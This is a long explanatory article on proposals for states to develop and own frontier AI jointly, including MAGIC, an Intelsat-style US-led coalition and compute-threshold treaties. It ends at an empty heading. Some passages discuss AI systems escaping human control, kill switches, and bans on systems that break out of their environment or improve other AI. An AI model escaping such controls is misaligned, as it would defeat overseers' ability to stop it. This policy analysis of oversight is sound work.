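# Multinational consortium proposals to develop and hold frontier AI in common

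## What it means for states to hold a frontier model in common

In a multinational AI consortium, several states would jointly pay for, govern and own the most capable AI models. Researchers, campaigners and some governments have proposed such consortia since 2023, usually by analogy with older joint ventures such as the particle physics laboratory CERN, the aircraft maker Airbus and the satellite organisation Intelsat. Nearly all of the proposed consortia are still plans. Private companies, most of them American or Chinese, build the leading models, and the joint European laboratory that the French presidency announced in *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) will not open before 2027.

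Much of the disagreement between the proposals arises because an AI model is a file, which can be copied and moved far more easily than a satellite or a particle accelerator.

### The model and its weights

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability reached so far. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report from the American policy research institute RAND, defines frontier models as those that match or exceed the most advanced models at the time of their development. Because the standard rises as models improve, a consortium that trained one excellent model and then stopped would own a frontier model only until somebody else built a better one.

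A frontier model is a neural network, a web of simple computing units in which every connection has a number called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes training as a process in which developers run huge quantities of text, images and other data through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. The first and most computationally intensive stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The trained model is a file containing the final weights.

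People in the field call the chips and running time "compute", and they measure a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. The Cambridge researcher Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts OpenAI's GPT-2 at about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and its successor GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as much. Belfield defines frontier models partly as those trained with the most compute so far. This measure is practical for regulators because a developer can report the size of a run before starting it, whereas a model's abilities often become clear only afterwards. But compute is only a proxy for those abilities, since better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations. Belfield concedes that large gains of that kind would weaken the case for institutions that work by counting chips.

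A model's weights take great effort to produce, but they are relatively compact and can be copied like any other file. Anyone with a working copy and enough chips can run the model, retrain it for new purposes or remove its safeguards. According to *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models while they serve users, a competitor could use a stolen model at negligible marginal cost. The thief also avoids having to do the research behind the model, which *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists among the reasons for guarding weights so closely.

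An owner cannot recall a model's weights once others have copied them. If a developer publishes weights and later wants to withdraw them, hosting sites can delete the file, which deters casual users, but people who have already downloaded it can keep it or post it elsewhere. Cancelling a device's encryption keys can stop future updates, according to *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (2026), but cannot recover weights that someone has already extracted. A watermark may help the owner prove theft later, but it does not stop private use.

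Sharing a model is awkward for an alliance of states because a country that leaves the consortium with the weights on its own servers keeps the model. It does lose its seat and any information its partners would have shared later, as it would if it left an ordinary defence pact.

### Using a model without holding it

Most users of frontier models have hosted access, which means they don't have the weights and instead send requests over a network to computers that the developer controls. The developer can limit, log or end this access, and can repair a fault for every user at once. With open weights, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. According to *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026), a paper on data protection, a person with the weights can query the model without limit and inspect its internals, while a person using a hosted service gets a limited number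 of queries and sees only what the service returns.

Open weights let a ministry keep sensitive data on its own machines and let researchers adapt a model to a small language. Hosted access lets a consortium share a dangerous model's benefits without handing out the model. However, developers can still copy part of the model's ability without access to its weights through distillation, which means training a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 three US security agencies accused six China-based companies of doing this at scale to American models. Distillation does not by itself carry anyone past the frontier, because it requires a stronger model to learn from, but it could shrink a consortium's lead even if the weights stayed secure.

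### Why states could split the bill

The economic case for pooling rests on the difference between training, which produces a model's weights, and inference, which is running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, compares training to writing a book and inference to printing copies. Writing the book costs the same however many people read it, while the cost of printing grows with the number of readers.

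In symbols, suppose that developing a model costs *F* and that each unit of use costs *c*. A state that builds alone and uses *q* units pays

*F* + *cq*.

If *n* states share development equally, each pays

*F*/*n* + *cq*.

An extra member lowers everyone's share of *F* and adds little or nothing to *F*. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) projects that the leading training run of 2028 will cost $6.6 billion. If *F* were that amount, ten states splitting it equally would owe $660 million each. The second term, the cost of serving each country's users, does not change with membership. A country whose citizens use the model twice as much needs roughly twice the computing capacity to serve them, whoever paid for the training.

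The formula makes the idea look better than it is. *F* is a recurring cost, because staying at the frontier takes repeated runs, many experiments and many failures, as Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge. The balance between the terms is also shifting toward *cq*, where pooling saves nothing. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers have since early 2025 drawn more of their gains from letting models compute for longer while they work on a problem, and that spending falls under *cq*.

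A more basic limit to the argument is that a private company also spreads *F* over its customers, and it may have far more of them than a consortium has members. The arithmetic shows why ten middle-sized states should not build ten separate models, but they could avoid that by renting one from a company instead of building one together. The case for joint ownership therefore needs reasons besides cost.

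### Why a state might want a share

Some states want to build frontier AI but lack the means. Abecassis and colleagues, a group of 29 researchers and policy specialists, estimated in late 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the European Union 5%. They call countries "AI bridge powers" if they have substantial talent, data and computing infrastructure but cannot sustain frontier development alone; other writers call them "middle powers". Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) similarly argues that these countries cannot match the United States and China across the whole chain of AI production, but it is more cautious about what they should do, advising them neither to aim for self-sufficiency nor to break off useful partnerships.

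A second motive is fear of the supplier's government. Abecassis and colleagues describe a choice between dependency and weakness. A state that adopts foreign models gives another country the means to restrict its service, copy its data or hold back the best capabilities, and a state that refuses them may fall behind economically and militarily. The fear stopped being hypothetical in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department cut off foreign access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 for some weeks. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey (2026), in *Access is Not Safety*, take the argument a step further. Even a guaranteed subscription, they point out, would give a country like Sweden no say in how developers train and test a model or how fast they push ahead. (Hatz also co-wrote the *Blueprint*, so these are not independent voices.)

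Joint ownership only partly answers this worry. The partnership proposed in the *Blueprint* would still run largely on American-designed chips, and its proponents say it assumes continued access to them. During a chip embargo, a member with the weights and a fully equipped data centre could keep running the current model but would struggle to train the next one.

Security is also a concern, because frontier model weights attract thieves, including foreign intelligence services. The *International AI Safety Report* presents evidence that AI data centres may not withstand the most capable of them. Companies lack the classified threat intelligence that governments have. As of December 2025, no theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed, but this is only partly reassuring because competent spies would keep a theft secret. Belfield proposes concentrating frontier training at a few heavily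 guarded sites under a joint project of allied governments. This would bring in more expertise, but each added government would also bring more people who might leak secrets.

The most ambitious motive is to end the race to develop advanced AI. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* describes a project that would hold at least a short monopoly on developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), often defined as AI that equals or surpasses people at almost all mental work. With no rival close behind, the project could slow down, even for a few months at a time, during an "intelligence explosion", a period when AI rapidly improves AI. Forethought also wants to prevent any single country from controlling the result.

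These motives do not all call for the same institution. A dozen middle powers could share costs and protect themselves against a cut-off without anyone else's permission, but they would add another competitor to the race. Ending the race requires the leading AI states to join or accept limits, and those states least need anyone else's money. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey write that a partnership of democracies would not favour safety by default, though it would give its members the option of doing so.

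### Developing, regulating and renting

Belfield distinguishes a consortium from an international regulator, two ideas that are easy to confuse, partly because both borrow from nuclear history. He proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear facilities. The new agency would check that national rules meet a common standard and, in time, audit data centres, but it would not train or own frontier models. A separate public-private partnership between the United States and its allies would carry out the training runs.

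An inspectorate can restrain developers in every country that accepts it, but it doesn't give a member state a model to fall back on if its supplier cuts it off. A joint developer gives its members a model but has no authority over outsiders. A plan for a world monopoly needs both a developer to build the permitted model and an inspectorate to make sure that nobody else builds a rival.

Renting is simpler, since a government contracts with a company for hosted access. The company keeps the weights, and the laws of its home country apply to the arrangement. Downloading an open model falls between renting and owning. The state has a copy that nobody can take away, but it has no influence over the next version, may face licence restrictions, and depends on a foreign developer continuing to publish. Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to press for an end to such releases as open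 models become more dangerous. They rate the multinational partnership as the only option that does well on competitiveness, sovereignty and cost. This rating needs some discounting, because they are assessing their own proposal and comparing an institution that does not exist with products whose faults are known.

### Four questions for every proposal

"In common" can cover very different arrangements, and four questions bring out most of the differences.

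1. **Who joins, and who votes?** A founding group might give each state one vote, weight votes by contribution, or leave daily decisions to a director. More members bring money and legitimacy, and usually slower decisions.
2. **Who pays?** Contributions need not be cash. In the *Blueprint*, members could also supply computing capacity, data or researchers, with rights in proportion, on the model of CERN.
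3. **Who holds the weights?** Ten states may share legal title to a file that sits in one building in one country. They may also each have a copy. These are opposite arrangements in practice, because a state with its own copy can run or alter the model however its partners vote.
4. **Who may use the models?** The circle could stop at member governments, or take in their companies, friendly non-members or the whole world. Abecassis and colleagues leave this to the founders, who could license the models, run them as a central service or publish them.

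Answering one question limits the possible answers to the rest. If the members publish the weights, for instance, they settle the third question and most of the fourth. They also make the second harder, because a treasury will ask why it should pay for something its neighbours can download.

The proposals fall into four groups. Under a treaty monopoly, states would forbid the most advanced training everywhere except at one international facility. A US-led coalition of allies would follow the model of Intelsat, which began as a treaty organisation running communications satellites with the United States as the leading partner. An "Airbus for AI" would pool the money, chips and researchers of middle powers so that they own a competitor to American and Chinese models. A "CERN for AI" would give scientists from many countries shared computers for research, most of which they would publish.

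## One treaty facility with a world monopoly on advanced AI

The most radical proposal for holding frontier AI in common is a treaty that would set up a single international research facility and outlaw advanced AI development everywhere else. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed it in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, published less than three weeks before the British government's AI Safety Summit that November. Andrea Miotti, who went on to run the campaign group ControlAI, has kept reworking the idea since.

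### The case for a single builder

Hausenloy and colleagues argue that someone has to supervise the training of an AI model and be able to abort it. They think auditing a finished model, as many regulatory schemes propose, is too late, because a model may pick up dangerous abilities while it trains, and because developers often learn what it can do only after releasing it to millions of people. Governments likewise control biological weapons without waiting for somebody to engineer one first.

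A company that stops to investigate a worrying result falls behind competitors that carry on, and the same is true of countries. A facility with a monopoly could spend a year investigating such a result without being overtaken.

A moratorium without a laboratory would also end the race, but nobody would be working with powerful systems to learn how to make them safe, and governments would have given up something valuable for little in return. With a laboratory, the ban could end once the scientists have good evidence that they can build such systems safely.

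The paper gives the facility four properties. It would be exclusive, the only institution in the world allowed to train advanced models. It would be safety-focused. Researchers would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, which was among the best available at the time, and redesign them until they could show that the models were interpretable and would stay within known limits. They would build something stronger only after showing this, and if they could not, they would stop and wait for new evidence. The facility would be secure, with isolated computers and vetted staff, perhaps in a neutral country such as Singapore. It would also be collective, open to every state, with members sharing the benefits.

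Hausenloy and colleagues expect the first products to be narrow scientific tools like AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. General-purpose systems that could do much of the world's paid work would come later, if at all.

### How the ban would work

The paper proposes two thresholds, both measured in the FLOP used in training. Above the lower "Frontier Threshold", a developer would face closer monitoring, reporting duties and regular audits by its own government. Above the higher "Horizon Threshold", which Hausenloy and colleagues suggest setting at 10²⁴ FLOP, training would be illegal outside MAGIC. GPT-4 had used about twenty times that amount and was already on sale, so the ban would have covered training at the existing frontier as well as beyond it.

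Enforcement would start with cloud providers, which rent out computing capacity. Each signatory would order the providers on its territory to refuse any training run above the limit, and signatories would check one another's enforcement. Hausenloy and colleagues think this would need no new domestic monitoring, because providers already track the size of their customers' jobs. They also cite an estimate by the researcher Lennart Heim that fewer than a hundred organisations, and probably about thirty, could gather enough chips to train a leading model. To make the ban last, members would keep a directory of advanced chips and refuse to export the chips, their designs or the machines that make them to any state that stayed out or broke the rules.

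The cloud-provider step does not cover Google and Meta, which train models in their own data centres, where no outside provider could stop a forbidden run. Governments would have to inspect those sites directly, which is more intrusive than asking a provider to consult its own records.

Hausenloy and colleagues want as many states as possible to join the ban, but very few people to work in the laboratory. They concede that openness and security conflict, since every nationality on the staff is another route for a leak. Scientists would be chosen on the basis of expertise, conflicts of interest and security checks, with international representation "as possible". They argue that a state with no scientists in the laboratory would still have reasons to sign, because it would gain a safer world and a share of the economic benefits. That may not be enough for a country that could build frontier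 models by itself, and the paper explicitly leaves political feasibility aside.

### Forerunners and successors

Others had sketched parts of this design earlier in 2023. In the *Financial Times* in April, the investor Ian Hogarth, soon to chair the British government's AI taskforce, described an "island", a sealed and heavily guarded facility that would be the only place where people could work on what he called God-like AI. In July *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposed an AI Safety Project, a collaboration like CERN that would give leading researchers computing power and access to advanced models. It might have worked in parallel with industry and had no monopoly.

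Within weeks, *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) set out in more detail how MAGIC would work. MAGIC would be the only exception to a worldwide cap on training. It would set and revise the cap, and certify the national regulators who would enforce it on everyone else. The paper also proposed a "kill switch", meaning the staff, communication lines and legal powers to halt a training run or withdraw a model from use, with regular drills. In one suggested drill, officials would have OpenAI take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes. Under the paper's timetable, one major country would cap training first, and most of the big AI powers would sign a treaty by November 2024, within a year of the summit. No such treaty was signed by then.

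The treaty text itself, which Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, published that November, is harsher than the policy paper and in one respect quite different. It sets a "Moratorium Threshold" at 10²⁴ FLOP and a "Danger Threshold", above which regulation begins, at 10²¹. Above the higher line it forbids possession and use as well as development, so ratifying it would have meant switching off GPT-4. And it contains no exemption for MAGIC. The parties promise only to negotiate an agency that would study powerful systems and could lift the limit once it had compelling evidence that it could build them safely. (The draft also defines FLOP as 32-bit operations. Developers mostly train large models with less precise arithmetic, so a lawyer could have some fun with that.)

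A year later, *A Narrow Path* (Miotti, Kasten and Bilge, 2024) proposed a plan in three phases. Countries would first pass laws that keep anyone from developing superintelligence for twenty years, then build international institutions strong enough to survive rivalry between states, and then work on the science of controllable AI. Miotti explained in the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI* that the plan keeps the joint laboratory but renames it the Global Unit for AI Research and Development, or GUARD. It would do riskier work than private companies may do and share results once it had proved them safe. A separate commission, modelled on the nuclear inspectorate, would do the monitoring. This separation fixes a defect in MAGIC, which would have decided the extent of its own monopoly.

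Other proposals keep the basic structure but set different limits. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compares several of them. Tolga Bilge's proposed treaty of 2023 would reserve training above 10²³ FLOP for a Joint AI Safety Laboratory. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, by Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues at the Canadian think tank CIGI, proposes an international laboratory, a political council, a scientific commission, an agency to set standards and a body to settle disputes. A small group of states could adopt the scheme first, but it would eventually have to cover every state. The *Summary* (2026) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, describes the draft agreement it favours, which would ban all training above 10²⁴ FLOP.

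The proposals in the table differ in whether the joint laboratory is itself subject to a ceiling, a difference that the shared label "CERN for AI" tends to hide.

| Proposal | Limit for ordinary developers | Who may go past it | Limit for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilge's treaty (2023) | 10²³ FLOP | Joint AI Safety Laboratory | 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| MAGIC (2023) | 10²⁴ FLOP | MAGIC | None fixed; MAGIC stops if it cannot show safety |
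| CIGI convention (2024) | "Tolerable" risk | International joint laboratory | "Unacceptable" risk, until adequate controls exist |
| *A Narrow Path* (2024) | Terms of a licence | GUARD | Superintelligence, for twenty years |
| MIRI (2026) | 10²⁴ FLOP | Nobody | 10²⁴ FLOP |

Bilge's upper limit is just above the estimated size of GPT-4, so his laboratory could have studied the systems of 2023 in depth but could not have trained much larger ones.

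### The plan of 1946

States have tried to negotiate something like this before. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, the US under secretary of state, published a plan for the international control of atomic energy. A panel chaired by David Lilienthal wrote most of the plan, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer was the panel's most influential member.

The Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority control the dangerous parts of nuclear work, from uranium mines to the plants that produced plutonium and enriched uranium, while nations did the safe parts under licence. It rejected a system in which countries ran their own nuclear plants, promised not to make bombs and accepted inspections. A plant that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb material, so inspectors would have had to judge intentions. Under the report's plan, cheating would be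 easy to recognise because a secret national enrichment plant would be a violation whatever its purpose. MAGIC uses the same logic, treating a very large private training run as a violation even if the developer only wants a better chatbot.

The report also covered what would happen if the plan failed. The Authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that if one state seized the plants on its soil, its rivals would have plants too. The state would still need perhaps a year to build a bomb.

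President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan at the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch added a demand for swift punishment of violators, which the great powers could not veto. The United States would give up its bombs only in stages, once the controls were working. Five days later, Andrei Gromyko made a Soviet counterproposal that reversed the order. Countries would first outlaw the weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and the great powers would keep their veto. In July the United States tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll. On 30 December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission endorsed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

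The quarrel over order was about more than procedure. Under Baruch's sequence the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and given up its bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the Americans would have disarmed on trust. Stalin had in any case already started a crash programme, with help from spies inside the Manhattan Project, and historians still disagree about whether he would have accepted any version. (Hausenloy and colleagues cite the secrecy of the Manhattan Project as proof that a huge programme can keep its secrets. It is an unfortunate example.)

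MAGIC has the same problem of who acts first, and Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a different answer. The United States and a few other countries would impose moratoria on their own companies, and a treaty would grow out of those. Unlike under Baruch's plan, the leader would make the first sacrifice, which gives rivals better reason to believe the offer, but Washington would have to stop its companies before China had promised anything. Miotti's *Taking control* proposes then using export controls on chips, sanctions and access to technical expertise to bring others in, but that leverage weakens as China makes more of its own chips. MAGIC also faces the veto question, because the United States and China would be the members most able to break the rules and the hardest to punish.

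The paper's historical model is the Montreal Protocol, under which states phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. That treaty reached universal membership, but manufacturers had substitutes to sell, so a country could give up the old chemicals without giving up refrigeration. A country that gives up frontier AI has no equivalent replacement until MAGIC produces one.

### How a compute limit goes stale

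Miotti likes to compare chips to uranium: both are physical, expensive and hard to hide, and chips come through a very narrow supply chain. The comparison fails in one important way. The amount of plutonium in a bomb has not shrunk much since the 1940s, but the computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls every year as researchers find better methods. Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the improvement at about sixfold a year. So an ability that cost 10²⁴ FLOP in October 2023 costs, *t* years later,

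10²⁴ / 6ᵗ.

By December 2026 the divisor is about 285 and the result is roughly 3.5 × 10²¹, close to the 10²¹ threshold at which Miotti's treaty starts to regulate. On the same trend, the result falls below that threshold around August 2027.

Suppose an H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2023, performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP then occupies a thousand H100s for about a month, which a cloud provider will notice. A run of 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP occupies sixteen, which fit in two servers, for less than a week, and the customer looks like a university department. MIRI's draft already covers any cluster equivalent to sixteen H100s, but it requires monitoring only for runs above 10²² FLOP, so the smaller run would fall below that threshold.

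If the limit stays fixed, developers can legally train more capable models as training methods improve. With the methods of December 2026, a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve as much as a run of about 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP with 2023 methods, or about fourteen times the compute used to train GPT-4.

Higher limits have become less effective over time than lower ones. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. A later treaty draft modelled on Intelsat sets its limit at 10²⁷ and would not have covered any of these models, though MAGIC's much lower cap presumably would have. A low cap can therefore keep blocking the leading laboratories for years, even as it becomes steadily less effective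 at restricting smaller developers.

Hausenloy and colleagues list this problem first among the limitations of their plan and propose lowering the threshold over time. Under Miotti's treaty, the parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to do so, but at a sixfold annual rate the limit would be six times too loose by the end of each year. Heim and Koessler, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, think regulators should revise compute thresholds as often as every couple of months, which would keep the limit from becoming more than about a third too loose between revisions. Treaty conferences do not usually work that fast, so in practice the parties would have to let an agency change the threshold without their approval. Lowering the threshold also brings more ordinary work under the treaty, so a promise to leave nearly all AI development undisturbed, which was reasonable at 10²⁴, becomes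 much harder to keep at 10²¹.

The sixfold figure, however, describes an industry developing AI as fast as it can. Researchers test new methods on large clusters and often train small models on the answers of large ones. An effective ban would prevent much of both, so the limit would probably have eroded more slowly under the treaty, though nobody knows by how much. MAGIC's own research would add to the problem, because part of it aims to get the same ability out of smaller networks. Hausenloy and colleagues warn that if such techniques leaked, others could use them to make the largest models far stronger.

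Miotti had largely stopped relying on training compute by 2024. In the Future of Life Institute Podcast interview, he calls it a very good but imperfect proxy and accepts that models which do more of their computing while answering a question challenge the scheme. *A Narrow Path* therefore adds other rules. One caps the total computing power of each data centre, so inspectors can work out in advance how long a cheat would need to train a forbidden model. Another treats a system that outperforms human remote workers as though it had crossed the compute limit. Others ban AI systems that improve other AI systems and systems that can break out of their environment. These rules address the danger more directly but are harder to check, since an inspector who can count chips cannot tell from them whether one program is improving another.

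### Would one project be safer than several?

Suppose the ban held. The simplest argument for a monopoly is then arithmetical. If *n* separate projects each have a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Five projects that each carry a 5% risk give a combined risk of about 23%. On these invented numbers, a single project could be four times as dangerous as each of the five and the total risk would still be slightly lower. Miotti makes the same point when he says that each additional actor multiplies the risk. A monopolist should also be more careful than a competitor, because it can take its time without falling behind a rival.

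This argument depends heavily on the independence assumption. If all five projects use the same methods and would fail for the same reason, five are hardly more dangerous than one, and merging them does little to reduce the risk. Merging would still provide extra time, which is valuable but limited. If MAGIC trained a model with 10²⁶ FLOP and then paused while outsiders stayed at a fixed cap of 10²⁴, the outsiders would match it in about two and a half years at the sixfold rate. To pause for longer, MAGIC would have to keep lowering the cap.

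Some people who accept the case for a ban think that exempting a laboratory defeats its purpose. The reason for the ban is that nobody, including an international civil service, knows how to build such systems safely. A system that escaped human control would be just as dangerous whoever had built it. An exemption is also awkward to defend in negotiations, because a ban that applies to everyone is a simpler rule. Defenders of MAGIC can answer that it would move slowly and stop when it lacked proof of safety. But its member governments would have joined partly for the benefits, and they might lose patience after a few years with little to show. A fixed ceiling like Bilge's answers this objection better than a promise of caution does, but it would prevent the laboratory from studying the systems people worry about most.

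Concentrated power is a separate problem, and it gets worse if the technical work goes well. If one facility had the only systems able to do most economic tasks, whoever controlled it would have more power than any company has now. That could be a voting majority, the host government or a faction of the staff. Miotti responds to the charge of authoritarianism by saying that the law already stops people from building nuclear weapons in their back gardens and nobody minds. He adds that if dangerous AI spreads first, containing it later will require far more invasive surveillance. Both points are sound defences of the ban, but they do little to justify the monopoly, since private nuclear weapons were banned without giving one organisation control of all nuclear weapons.

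One facility is also a single point of failure. A thief needs to break in only once, and there is no rival laboratory to expose a mistaken belief about which designs are safe. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that a variety of approaches and research groups would probably speed up safety research. They also admit that they have little empirical evidence that the safer kinds of AI they hope to develop are achievable, and that these systems may be weaker and less useful. The plan would therefore probably slow the research it most needs to speed up, though it would also give that research more time. Whether this tradeoff is a good one depends on how long the ban would last.

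Mutual inspection might gain similar time without a merger. *Introducing Plan A*, a proposal on the blog Astral Codex Ten, would station American and Chinese auditors in each other's data centres and chip factories until each side could account for at least 98.5% of the other's chips. The two governments would then coordinate their AI research. Neither would have to entrust the only advanced AI to a new world body, but they would have to keep agreeing with each other.

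Hausenloy and colleagues also propose a fallback, a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. They describe it as more adaptable than MAGIC but less secure and harder to control. It would restore competition between ideas, and one bad director could no longer set the direction of all advanced AI research. It also resembles the 1946 plan to scatter nuclear plants so that no country could seize them all. But that plan relied on the months a country would need to make a bomb after seizing a plant, whereas a government that seized one of the laboratories could start running its models the same day.

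## A US-led coalition modelled on Intelsat

In a proposal written for the research organisation Forethought in January 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill describes a jointly owned project that he calls "Intelsat for AGI". The United States would win most votes, but its allies could restrain it on a few large questions. MacAskill's first requirement was political feasibility, which Hausenloy and colleagues had set aside when they designed MAGIC, so he looked for an arrangement that the United States might accept.

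Like MAGIC, the project would have a monopoly, because its members would ban frontier training outside it. But it would begin with nine countries and aim to build AGI and then superintelligence. MacAskill defines AGI more strictly than some writers do, requiring the AI to match people at every level of expertise and to cost less.

MacAskill compares this plan with three alternatives. A project run by the US government alone would give one country enormous power and other countries no formal claim on the benefits. Regulated private companies would keep racing one another, and they would probably guard their models less well than governments could. A UN project would have more legitimacy, but it would require concessions to authoritarian states and might stall in the Security Council. He also says that his own plan would be more bureaucratic than a US-only project and that more people could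 leak its secrets. Compared with private companies, it would concentrate power and probably reduce innovation, and it would be less likely than a UN project to include China.

### What Intelsat was

In the early 1960s the United States was behind in the space race but ahead in communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the US government wanted a quick victory and a network that would extend American influence to developing countries. It also wanted to stop the telephone company AT&T from building a satellite network first. AT&T planned to use medium-altitude satellites that moved across the sky, which required expensive ground stations. It had little commercial reason to serve anything except the busy routes between rich countries.

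In August 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company with a mandate to build a global satellite system together with other nations. The US government had given little thought to how this would work. It chose to negotiate with Western Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia, and avoided the UN, partly because it expected developing countries to demand one vote each. Two years later the governments signed interim agreements that set up Intelsat. Intelsat owned the satellites, COMSAT managed the system, and other companies competed for the contracts to build it. Members contributed capital and received satellite service, a return on their money and free access to the technical information.

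Votes and investment both followed a country's expected use of the system, which negotiators estimated from telephone traffic. They counted long domestic calls as well, so calls to Hawaii and Puerto Rico raised the American share. The United States started with 60.1% of the votes and a guarantee that new members could never push it below 50.5%. (These figures don't quite fit together. New members could take at most 17% of the votes, which would reduce 60.1% to 49.9%, so the starting share was probably nearer 61%.)

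For fourteen kinds of important decision, the United States needed another 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia together had only 8.5%, so some Europeans had to agree. If members were still deadlocked after 60 days over matters such as budgets, contracts or launches, the requirement fell to 8.5%, and the Europeans could no longer block the decision by themselves. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

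European governments accepted American control partly because it was temporary. The interim agreements committed the members to negotiate definitive ones, and both sides expected the American technical lead to have shrunk by then. Those talks began in 1969, and the new agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the American vote at 40%, regardless of how much the country used the system. COMSAT had to hand over management by 1979, and members gained a procedure for setting up separate regional systems, which the interim agreements had not allowed.

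Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and reached every continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. Its Soviet rival, Intersputnik, started in 1971 and stayed small. Regional satellites and fibre-optic cables later took much of Intelsat's business, and its members privatised it in 2001.

### How far the precedent carries

The United States could have built the satellite network alone. COMSAT's share offering raised $200 million and was oversubscribed, and the company had ordered the first satellite before any ally signed. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but concluded that they couldn't. Intelsat is therefore good evidence that a dominant country will sometimes share a strategic technology without being forced to. It also shows that a small group can reach agreement quickly if it postpones the hardest questions.

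Much of what the United States gained from Intelsat in 1964 came from sharing it with other countries. The network was meant to win them over, and a satellite link was useless without a ground station at the far end, so the United States needed foreign governments to cooperate. An American AI company, by contrast, can serve customers abroad from a data centre at home. Forethought replies that the United States now depends on its allies for chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML. This gives the allies more bargaining power than in 1964, though it could also slow the negotiations.

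Military use is a harder problem. In the 1960s, armed forces built separate satellites for classified uses, but American export rules still made it difficult for Intelsat to get technical information from military systems. A single AGI model could plan a military campaign, break into computer networks and design weapons, so governments could not easily separate the civilian product from the military one. One reader who replied to *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought security was the key question for a multilateral project. To address this, Forethought proposes limiting membership to close allies or giving only the founders full access to the technology.

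The AI companies are also in a stronger position than AT&T was in 1962, when the US government controlled every American rocket that could launch a satellite and AT&T had not yet built its global network. Today private companies own nearly all the AI chips and already sell frontier models to the public.

The analogy is weakest on the promise to renegotiate. MacAskill's draft treaty calls for definitive arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. Europeans in 1964 could expect to be stronger when the second round of talks began. But if AGI speeds up AI research, the allies could be much weaker after five years, and the United States might no longer need their chips. Forethought acknowledges that a growing American lead would make Washington less willing to offer such a trade, but the lead would also make Washington less likely to honour one.

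In Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, MacAskill and his colleagues argue that the first AGI project could become a de facto world government, so they recommend an explicitly temporary arrangement. But it would be very hard to hold an organisation to an expiry date once it had become a world government.

### Who would own it and who would build it

The nine founders would be the members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. MacAskill chose the first five because they already share secrets and the other four because their importance to the chip supply gives them leverage. He concedes that the list is unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to get any international control over AGI.

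MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding members, although it makes the most advanced chips, to make China more likely to join. He suggests that Taiwan could join later as "Chinese Taipei" and perhaps buy equity cheaply in return for providing chip factories. China could also join later, but not as a founder, because he assumes the US would refuse.

The founders would divide the equity as follows:

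- The United States would hold 52%.
- The other eight founders would hold 15% between them.
- Countries "in good standing", which include non-members that refrain from frontier training, would receive 10%, half of it divided equally and half by population.
- Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23% in stages, as the project needed money for larger training runs.

A country would need more than 1% of the investment to get a seat on the board of governors. MacAskill does not explain how the eight smaller founders would divide their 15%. If they split it in proportion to the size of their economies, New Zealand's share would be well under 1%, too small for a seat.

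The project would own the models but hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build them, as Intelsat did with its satellites. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt. MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, but he thinks the larger lead over rivals would be worth it.

A company that lost the contract would be banned from its most important work. But under the draft treaty, the project could approve a large outside training run if inspectors verified that the model would not learn to automate AI research. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explains that the aim is to restrict only the most dangerous abilities and encourage helpful ones such as forecasting. MacAskill is unsure whether developers can separate the two, because a model good enough at programming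 and mathematics to be worth selling may already be good at AI research.

### Counting the votes

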